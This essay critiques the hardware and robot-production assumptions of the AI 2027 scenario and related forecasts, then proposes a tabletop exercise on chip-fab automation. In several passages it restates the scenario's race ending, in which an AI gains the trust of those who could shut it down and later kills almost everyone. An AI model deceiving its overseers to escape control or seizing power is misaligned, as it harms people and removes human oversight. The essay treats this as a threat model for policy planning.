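*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario for this purpose. It follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. In the story, AI becomes better than people at every mental task by the end of 2027. It has a "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control and the United States and China sign a treaty.

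The table applies the checklist. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2024.

| Question | Answer in *AI 2027* | Passage or number |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | Mostly by extrapolation | China's stock doubles from 1.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026 |
| Who builds and repairs | Workers directed by AI, then robots; nothing on fab maintenance | AI instructs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses |
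| Robots | A million a month during 2028 | Starts with converting 10% of US car factories |
| Limiting suppliers | TSMC, but no toolmaker or memory maker | TSMC makes over 80% of American AI chips in August 2027 |
| Decisions about manufacturing | Yes, mainly from 2028 | Both governments create special economic zones; fabs switch to chips that comply with the treaty |

Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to a separate compute forecast for chip production, so that forecast is also worth checking for how they treat suppliers.

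In the story, AI doesn't speed up chipmaking until the end of 2027. By the middle of that year, it makes algorithmic research ten times faster, while computing power grows at its normal speed. Each normally accounts for about half of AI progress, so overall progress becomes about five times faster ((10 + 1)/2 = 5.5). This speedup comes from Forethought's software loop alone. Doubting that robots can maintain an etcher is therefore not a reason to reject the story up to this point, though there may be other reasons.

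Even at the normal speed, the world's computing power for AI grows about 3.3-fold in the 14 months from mid-2026 to August 2027. In mid-2026, China has 3 million H100-equivalents, about 12% of the world total, which implies 25 million worldwide. In August 2027, China's main site has 5 million, which is 60% of the national total, and China has 10% of the world total. That implies about 83 million worldwide.

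Could fabs make that many chips without robots? A footnote in the scenario equates 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units with 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 each. At that rate, the extra 58 million H100-equivalents would take about 7.8 million units. If each unit contains four large dies, and a wafer yields 48 working dies as in the earlier example, they would need about 650,000 wafers, or 46,000 a month. That is a little more than the capacity of two fabs of the size TSMC first planned for Arizona. Chipmakers could take this capacity from phone chips, but memory and packaging would be harder to find.

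The same arithmetic shows that two figures for OpenBrain are inconsistent. It has 20% of the world's computing power in August 2027, which would be about 17 million H100-equivalents, but a footnote for September gives its project 100 million. The footnote may be a slip, since its number is closer to the world total, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to copy the figures into a model.

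### A million robots a month

Manufacturing starts to change in 2028. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and begins to buy car factories in February. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that 10% of the factories could make 100,000 robots a month. In their scenario, production is then on course for a million a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, production reaches that rate by the end of the year.

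The first step assumes one robot for each car the factory used to make. At that ratio, a million robots a month would take every car factory in the country. Factories could instead make ten robots in place of each car if the robots were small, but the scenario doesn't specify which happens.

The schedule is also tight. In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière give six months as the fastest time for converting a car plant. If work began in February, it would finish shortly after the middle of the year even if every plant matched that record. The date in the race ending is easier to defend.

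A million a month is 12 million a year, which is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, and *AI 2027* reaches it two years earlier. The two figures cover different machines, though, because the scenario's total includes vehicles and specialised assembly equipment, and many of its robots can't move around. By a loose enough definition, 12 million is unremarkable, since Denain and Rivière report that companies made about 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025.

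If a tenth of the scenario's robots are humanoids, that would be 1.2 million a year at the end of 2028, six times the 200,000 that the Epoch AI study assumes for 2027. None of the wartime cases in that study grew that fast in a year.

The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about who directs the work. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers and managers throughout. In *AI 2027*, close to a million superintelligent AIs are in charge, tracking every delivery and telling each worker which part to install. The conversion goes about five times faster than American industry's did in the Second World War, a factor that Kokotajlo and colleagues call a reasonable guess. They give little weight to a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. That seems right, because Nvidia sold Musk the chips and a data centre needs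 far fewer specialised machines than a fab does.

The Epoch AI study suggests that most of the scenario's number depends on superintelligence, but it doesn't refute the number. A planner who wants a scenario without superintelligence shouldn't reuse this one's robot projections.

### How fast the robot economy doubles

From 2028, most of the new factories in the special economic zones make equipment for more factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster if it could buy from the rest of the economy. The figure is close to the estimates from Forethought and Binder, but it isn't independent support for them because the appendix refers readers to Forethought's work and largely agrees with it.

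The appendix adds one calculation of its own. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year, weighing about 1.5 million tons in total. Scaling the Empire State Building's weight up by floor area puts the factory at about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in under five months.

The method doesn't work for chips. A fab that finishes 240,000 wafers a year ships about 30 tonnes of silicon, since a 300 mm wafer weighs roughly 125 grams. If the fab weighed as much as the car factory, it would take about 20,000 years to produce its own weight. This shows why a doubling time based on car factories can't be applied to AI hardware, though nobody would measure a fab this way. The time it takes to make another fab depends on toolmakers and their suppliers, which the scenario doesn't describe.

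Trade with the human economy has a similar limit. The zones can buy steel, trucks and used machine tools because the rest of the world has plenty, but they can't buy many EUV machines from anyone except ASML, since existing fabs are using theirs.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and think AI's progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The million robots a month is better read as an illustration of a mechanism than as a forecast for 2028.

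AI Futures Project has since moved the date of superintelligence. In its *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't acted. If the robot build-up followed within a year, as it does in *AI 2027*, production would reach 12 million robots a year in 2031. The upper end of the Epoch AI range would be almost as high by then, even without superintelligent managers.

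### Plans, slumps and slower robots

In other scenarios, different factors set the pace. *AI 2040* recommends, but doesn't predict, "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes limits on how quickly anyone can deploy new computing power and robots. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which AI disappoints investors. *Android Dreams* is a robotics forecast informed by its writer's time with Tesla's Optimus humanoid project.

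| Scenario | What sets the pace of growth | Passage or number |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Governments | At most one doubling a year, through a cap-and-trade system for compute |
| Centre for Future Generations, one scenario | Investors | Private funding for huge new training facilities "dries up" |
| *Android Dreams* | Progress in robotics, at first held back by a lack of training data | Robots produce half of world GDP by 2045 |

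Plan A answers the question about decisions better than *AI 2027*, because manufacturing is part of the policy. In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a limited number of permits and companies buy and sell them. According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, GDP growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. That rate, which doubles output every 13 or 14 months, is just below the cap.

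A cap slows growth only if companies could otherwise grow faster. In *AI 2027*, the world's computing power grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so a cap of one doubling a year would slow it. But much of that growth could come from moving existing wafers to AI, which can't continue for long. Suppose AI already used nearly all advanced wafers, wafer output grew by 30% a year in line with ASML's plans, and each wafer delivered 35% more computing power every year (an assumed figure). Total computing power would then grow by about 76% a year, so the shortage of machines would limit growth and the cap would have no effect.

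A high price for permits would show that the policy was holding companies back. If permits were nearly free, the delay would be due to limited capacity at Zeiss and ASML, even if governments took credit for it, and it would end when those suppliers expanded.

Critics can object that a scenario with growth of 85% a year doesn't properly account for memory, packaging, fab equipment and grid connections. A defender can reply that these already slow growth, but not by enough to rule out such rates, and that AI good enough to automate AI research would probably soon produce robots able to build power plants and fabs. The first claim can't be judged without a number for each supplier. The second is reasonable as a claim about capability, but it leaves out the time needed to order, build and qualify machines once the robots can do the work.

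Plan A also puts auditors in chip factories to check where new chips go, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. This is practical while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. If robots made it easy to build chip factories in many countries, the auditors would have to find the factories first. Automating chipmaking could therefore undermine the plan's enforcement while also making possible the growth that the plan permits.

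In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario suggests a variant in which governments heavily restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A relies more on slowing algorithmic progress, while the world builds many more data centres. A planner choosing between the two needs a forecast of fab automation, because the variant depends on fabs staying few and hard to build.

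In the Centre for Future Generations' disappointing scenario, geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty deter investors, and AI's practical uses fail to bring the promised transformation. Hardware supply would adjust late, because chipmakers have already ordered EUV machines for 2028. Unless they cancelled those orders, new capacity would keep arriving after the money for data centres had gone. Chips would become cheaper, which would help any developer that could still pay for them. A planner using this scenario should add what happens to the half-built fabs, since a later recovery would be much faster if chipmakers finished them.

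*Android Dreams* implies a slower build-up than *AI 2027* does. Suppose robots of this kind produced a thousandth of world GDP in 2025, which is only a guess, and the rest of the economy stayed the same size. To reach half of GDP by 2045, their output would have to grow about a thousandfold, or double every two years. That is roughly half the growth rate of the special economic zones. But robots could produce half of GDP by driving, cooking and building houses while people still cleaned the etchers in fabs, so their share of GDP is a poor measure of fab automation.

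### When a scenario can leave hardware out

Scenarios often have a good reason not to describe chip production. Building a fab takes about three years, so a scenario that covers the next 12 months can treat the number of fabs as fixed. Even if the Samsung engineer's highest estimate were right, capacity would be less than 4% higher after one year.

A scenario's purpose can also justify leaving out detail about hardware. If an exercise is about how ministers respond to an AI-run cyberattack over a weekend, the players need to know which data centres and power stations exist, but not how many more there will be in 2030. Long descriptions of manufacturing steps such as mirror polishing would distract them.

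A quick check is to make the hardware in the scenario grow twice as fast, then half as fast, and see whether any decisions or outcomes change. In *AI 2027*, several do.

The clearest case is the treaty in the slowdown ending. In July 2028 the two sides agree to replace their chips with new ones that can only run AI that obeys the treaty. Fabs begin to switch in August, and by October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. That share is believable, because if the world's stock of chips still grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, the last three months of production make up about 23% of the stock.

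The scenario allows too little time to make the new chips. Making and packaging an advanced chip takes five to six months, so even with a finished design on 1 August 2028, the first new chips would be ready in January 2029. Superintelligent AI might shorten this, but the scenario doesn't describe how. The new chips would need about another year of production to outnumber the old ones by two to one, unless both sides switched off old chips and accepted a large loss of computing power.

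In the scenario, the treaty prevents a war, but with realistic delays each side would have to trust the other for at least five months before any new chip was in place. The scenario's appendix on verification describes a possible solution, which is to seal an existing processor and a monitoring device inside a tamper-resistant box. That would avoid the wait for new wafers, so a planner adapting the scenario could use it for the first stage of the treaty.

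The balance of power between the United States and China also depends on factories. In the scenario, OpenBrain has far more computing power than DeepCent by 2028, and the two AIs divide future resources according to how powerful each side is. But Kokotajlo and colleagues use American car production as the starting point for robots and give no matching figure for China. If China began with twice the factory capacity and both countries doubled theirs every year, the United States would need a one-year head start to match it. China might then have a much stronger bargaining position than the scenario gives it.

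In the race ending, slower robot production would mostly delay the catastrophe. Starting from 12 million robots a year at the end of 2028 and doubling annually, production would reach about 34 million a year by mid-2030, when the AI kills almost everyone. Assuming the AI needs that production rate, it would have to wait until autumn 2032 if production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually. If production reached only 1.5 million a year at the end of 2030, the lower end of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, the AI would have to wait until mid-2035. These delays are probably too long, because Denain and Rivière's figures cover only humanoids.

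A slower robot build-up wouldn't necessarily save anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think people lose their last realistic chance of control in December 2027, before the build-up begins, because by then the AI has won the trust of the people who could shut it down. To reject that conclusion on hardware grounds, a critic would have to argue that the technicians, miners and electricians the AI still needs could notice the danger and stop work in time.

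## Writing a scenario exercise that includes hardware automation

Whether technicians and electricians could stop work in time depends on what many people would decide under pressure. A scenario with a single storyline has to assume those decisions, but in a tabletop exercise participants make them. The exercise is a structured role-play in which they act for governments or companies as a scenario unfolds, while a control team determines the result of each move. Several organisations have published accounts of tabletop exercises about AI. Most cover factories only briefly, but much of their method can be reused.

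### What published exercises offer

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, without seeing what the others choose. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice.

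The standard game counts computing power as one part of a team's "AI R&D capacity", along with researchers and data, so a team can raise the same score by recruiting scientists or by investing in chipmaking. The designers later added a separate rule for computing power at a participant's request. Players still fought over chips, and in about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over TSMC's fabs.

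The facilitators concluded that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress but don't stop it. That may be true in the real world, but we would expect the same result from a game in which chips are only part of a score.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the moves and co-wrote the study, and only 17 of the 43 games had completed record forms. The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to persuade players that rapid progress was possible. They recommend narrower games about specific problems, and an exercise about chip factories would be one.

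To choose scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) listed 25 uncertain factors, kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. This gave 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios.

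An end to the chip shortage and a disruption of Taiwan's supply were both among the 25 factors, but CFG left them out of the nine because it saw them mainly as causes of other developments. This makes sense for general scenarios about AI, but an exercise about hardware has to include them. CFG's growth rates don't transfer either, because they are for the largest single training run, not the world's total computing power. CFG assumes that the computing power used for that run grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year at first and then more slowly.

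The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a plan by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and repeatedly asking "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if no actor could do better by changing course, given what the others are doing. When the project's own writers tried this, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. They realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause didn't exist yet, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

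The same test applies to a fab subsidy. Suppose a government pays for two new fabs. They need EUV machines, which are scarce, so fabs in another country wait longer for theirs. That country's government then offers ASML money too. The first subsidy has moved chip production from one country to another without increasing the total.

The closest precedent for a game about chips is a 2021 exercise by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes how 30 participants played the United States, China and Taiwan over four one-year turns, starting with a fault that halted three TSMC fabs. The control team tracked global chip supply and demand, using a model that gave particular weight to ASML and to Japanese suppliers of light-sensitive chemicals. But no team played ASML, and the game was about Chinese pressure on Taiwan rather than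 automation.

### The decision and the variables

The procedure from here on is a proposal. It borrows simultaneous secret moves from Intelligence Rising, the filtering of combinations from CFG and the question about equilibrium from the AI Futures Project. The variables, added roles, thresholds and growth cases are new and untested.

The first step is to choose a decision that the organisation paying for the exercise could make. For example, a European government could decide whether to pay half the cost of a second polishing hall for EUV mirrors in 2027, before anyone has ordered the mirrors. The supplier may not want to take that risk alone. A question like "How should Europe respond to automated chipmaking?" is too broad.

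The next step is to choose four or five variables that could change the answer. The table gives two versions of each. Both versions of the first variable assume that AI already does much of the desk work.

| Variable | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work automated first | Maintenance in fabs | Construction of fabs |
| EUV output after 2028 | Stays near 110 machines a year | Grows by 30% a year or more |
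| Humanoid robots made in 2030 | 200,000 | 3 million |
| Where the critical steps are | In the same countries as today | China also makes EUV machines |
| Wait for a grid connection | Five years | Under two years |

Five variables with two versions each give 32 combinations. Robots are unlikely to take over construction first if companies make few of them, which rules out eight combinations. Automated construction would add few chips if EUV output stayed flat, which rules out eight more combinations, except that four of them were already excluded, so 20 remain.

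Maintenance first with few robots stays on the list, because staffing fabs takes relatively few of them.

The planner can then group the 20 combinations into three cases with different implications for the decision, since ten cases would be too many for an afternoon. Recording why each combination was dropped is worthwhile, because a dropped combination isn't necessarily unlikely. CFG considered one combination plausible but left it out because others mattered more to policymakers.

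### Two clocks

AI developers can release a new model every few months, but a fab takes about three years to build. Short turns suit model releases, but the game then ends before anything physical that players order arrives. For example, a game that Contrary Research wrote for a retreat covers two years in six-month rounds. One of its sample moves is to spend $15 billion on domestic chip fabs and fast-track the permits. On a 36-month schedule, a fab started in the first round would be ready a year after the game ends.

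An exercise can use two clocks instead. Players place physical orders at the start of each two-year turn. Every six months of game time, the control team issues a bulletin on what AI and robots can now do, and the AI developers may change their plans in response.

A delivery board shows when each order arrives. A class of technicians is ready within the current turn, an EUV machine arrives in the next turn, and a new fab starts to contribute halfway through that turn. If AI and robots cut the fab project to 22 months, the fab is ready before the current turn ends. Players can see what the speedup is worth without an explanation of critical paths.

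### Adding the missing roles

The designers of Intelligence Rising tried extra teams in early versions of the game. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. The same could happen to a toolmaker or a union if the control team only added it as a player, so each new role needs control over something scarce that other players want.

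| Role | What it controls | A choice it faces |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Who gets each EUV machine | Expand before orders are certain, or make customers wait |
| Fab operator | How many wafers go to AI chips | Stop machines to adapt them for robots, or keep producing |
| Builder | Construction crews | Send crews to a fab or to a data centre |
| Utility | New power connections | Serve chipmakers, AI companies or households first |
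| Robot maker | Robots and the engineers who set them up | Serve demanding fabs or easier markets |
| Union | The work of technicians and electricians | Accept robots in return for job guarantees, or strike |

The union shows why the question about equilibrium matters. A strike does less damage once robots do most of the maintenance, so the union has a reason to strike before then. Chipmakers that expect this may stockpile finished chips or offer the union a better deal. Players would not think of any of this if the technicians were only a number on the control team's spreadsheet.

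Adding these roles to two governments and two AI developers makes ten, which is manageable. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of an exercise based on *AI 2027* with about a dozen people, one of whom played the entire AI safety community. The *agi animals wargame* adapted that exercise to a particular industry. Its organisers ran the original once unchanged, then wrote a new scenario with roles such as meat producers and makers of alternative proteins. They assigned roles by participants' expertise and ran four rounds in three hours.

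Expertise matters even more for chips, because few people know what a fab operator can do in two years. Participants in the expert workshop in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) mapped the actions, challenges and stakeholders at two or three stages of the chip supply chain before they imagined any futures. A control team could prepare in the same way to find out which roles it has missed. The participants then designed ideal futures, but an exercise that tests a plan also needs undesirable ones.

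### Three turns at three speeds

The control team needs figures for computing power before play begins. In this example, 100 stands for all the AI computing power installed worldwide during 2026. The figure for each later year is

last year's figure × (1 + growth in wafers) × 1.35.

The last factor assumes that better chips deliver 35% more computing power per wafer each year. The formula also assumes that AI's share of wafers stays the same, although the fab operator can raise it if there is enough memory and packaging.

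In the slow case, wafer output grows by 14% a year throughout, the industry projection for advanced chips. In the middle case, it grows by 18% a year for two turns, close to the top of the Samsung engineer's estimate, and then by 30%, the yearly increase ASML has in mind for its machines. In the fast case, the rates are 18%, 30% and 50%. The middle and fast cases start at the same rate because most of the machines that will arrive by 2028 are already on order.

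| Turn | Slow | Middle | Fast | Decision the turn forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2027–28) | 240 | 250 | 250 | Pay for the polishing hall? |
| 2 (2029–30) | 560 | 640 | 780 | Which countries' fabs get the scarce machines? |
| 3 (2031–32) | 1,300 | 2,000 | 3,200 | Limit where companies may build fabs, or let them spread? |

The figures are for the last year of each turn. At the end of the first turn, the cases differ by only about 7%, probably too little to detect. But if the hall takes three years to build and the government waits for the second turn, the first extra mirrors won't come until 2032. To make the decision matter, the control team can rule that the fast case falls back to the middle one if nobody pays for the hall in time. That would cut the 2032 figure from 3,200 to 2,000. In the slow case, the hall stands empty and the government has wasted its money.

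In the second turn, the toolmaker must choose among customers whose governments are all pressuring it. By the third turn, the spread of fabs in the fast case has become a security question because it makes a treaty like Plan A harder to enforce. A government worried about this may regret having paid for the hall.

Computing power grows 13-fold in the slow case too. Better chips account for a factor of about six and extra wafers for only 2.2. If the decision depends on total computing power, the assumption about chip design may therefore matter more than the one about factories. The control team should try a rate of chip improvement below 35% before settling on the cases.

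The fast case limits growth to 50% a year, even though Binder and Forethought both arrive at doubling times of about a year. The limit is based on how many new EUV machines each growth rate would require. If 300 were in use at the end of 2025, ASML's plans would bring the number to 560 by the end of 2028. Growth of 30% a year would then require 168 new machines in 2029 and 218 in 2030. Doubling capacity in 2031 would require 946, more than four times as many as the year before. Growth of 50% would require 473, about twice as many as the year before, which is comparable to the wartime expansions in the Epoch AI study.

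### Indicators and thresholds

An indicator is an observable quantity, chosen in advance, that helps show which case is coming true. Computing power is a poor indicator here because it differs between the cases only at a late stage. The cases should differ sooner on the three indicators below.

| Indicator | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines shipped in 2029 | Under 90 | 90–135 | Over 135 |
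| Fall in maintenance hours per machine, 2026–2030 | Under 20% | 20–45% | Over 45% |
| Months from planning a fab to a good yield | Over 32 | 25–32 | Under 25 |

The thresholds lie roughly midway between the values for the three cases. For example, increasing the number of machines from 560 by 14%, 18% or 30% would take 78, 101 or 168 new ones in 2029. The maintenance thresholds assume falls of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the fab thresholds are based on the earlier project lasting 36, 29 or 22 months. ASML's order book at the end of 2028 would give an early idea of the first indicator, because customers order these machines at least a year ahead.

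In the slow case, shipments would fall below the 110 machines that ASML may be able to build in 2028. The control team would have to explain the shortfall, perhaps by having customers cancel orders. If newer chips need EUV for more of their layers, all the shipment thresholds should be higher.

Shipments also measure growth rather than automation. Maintenance hours measure automation, if they include contractors and remote operators. If shipments are in the fast column and maintenance hours in the slow one, the industry is growing quickly with human labour. A government should then train more technicians, but one that looked only at shipments might cut training. The third indicator works only within one country, because construction times differ so much between countries.

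At the end of each turn, the control team gives players rough values for three indicators and asks each player to write down which case they think they are in. Comparing the answers afterwards shows which indicators people noticed. The organisation can keep tracking the same indicators after the exercise.

### What the results can support

An exercise can't establish how fast chip production will grow, because the control team chose the growth rates beforehand. It also can't establish how likely each case is, or what ASML or a real union would do.

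Repeating the exercise helps only with questions about the players. CNAS ran its game once and calls the outcome indicative rather than predictive. RAND, a US research organisation, has run its crisis exercises about AGI far more often. Its researcher Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, or almost six per scenario. Even six runs are too few to estimate closely how often groups would make a given choice. If all six groups paid for the polishing hall, the share of similar groups that would do so could still be as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level (0.61⁶ is about 5%).

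An exercise is good at exposing gaps in a plan. Players may discover that their fab depends on a machine nobody has ordered, or that the government and the toolmaker each expect the other to pay for the mirrors. The organisers can then check these problems with the real suppliers. RAND ran an exercise of this kind with US officials and industries that use chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* reports that there are generally no good short-term responses if a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan disrupts the chip supply. This finding is a strong reason to look at options that take years to prepare, though it isn't evidence of how likely the disruption is.

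### How such exercises go wrong

A control team under time pressure tends to treat robots as either useless or perfect, because it wants a yes-or-no answer. A sign of this is that maintenance hours stay at 100% for two turns and then drop to zero. It helps to write a card for each robot with the share of jobs it can do, its speed and the human hours each job still takes. The team can then use bulletins to improve one number at a time.

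New fab capacity that lacks the necessary tools is harder to spot, because a large budget makes it look realistic. The control team should keep a ledger of EUV machines and compare the number in new fabs with the number the toolmaker has delivered. If the fabs have more, someone has added machines that were never delivered. The same check works for sets of mirrors and for high-bandwidth memory.

Players also tend to assume that money and permits are enough to secure electricity. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. When participants discussed what was holding AI companies back, they often called for more investment and looser energy rules. Looser rules may speed up permits, but companies would still have to wait for transformers. If data centres can open in the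 game without anyone having ordered a transformer or a turbine, the exercise has made power unlimited. The utility should start each turn with a fixed number of gigawatts and get more only if it ordered the equipment in time.

Some players will know the ending because they have read *AI 2027* or because a colleague took part in an earlier run. The control team can recognize them because they prepare in the first turn for a crisis that nothing in the briefing suggests. In this exercise, the team can largely prevent the problem by waiting until the players have decided whether to pay for the hall, then rolling a die to choose the case, so that even the team doesn't know the ending when the players decide. The three cases hardly differ in the first turn, so the team can announce a figure of about 250 before the roll.
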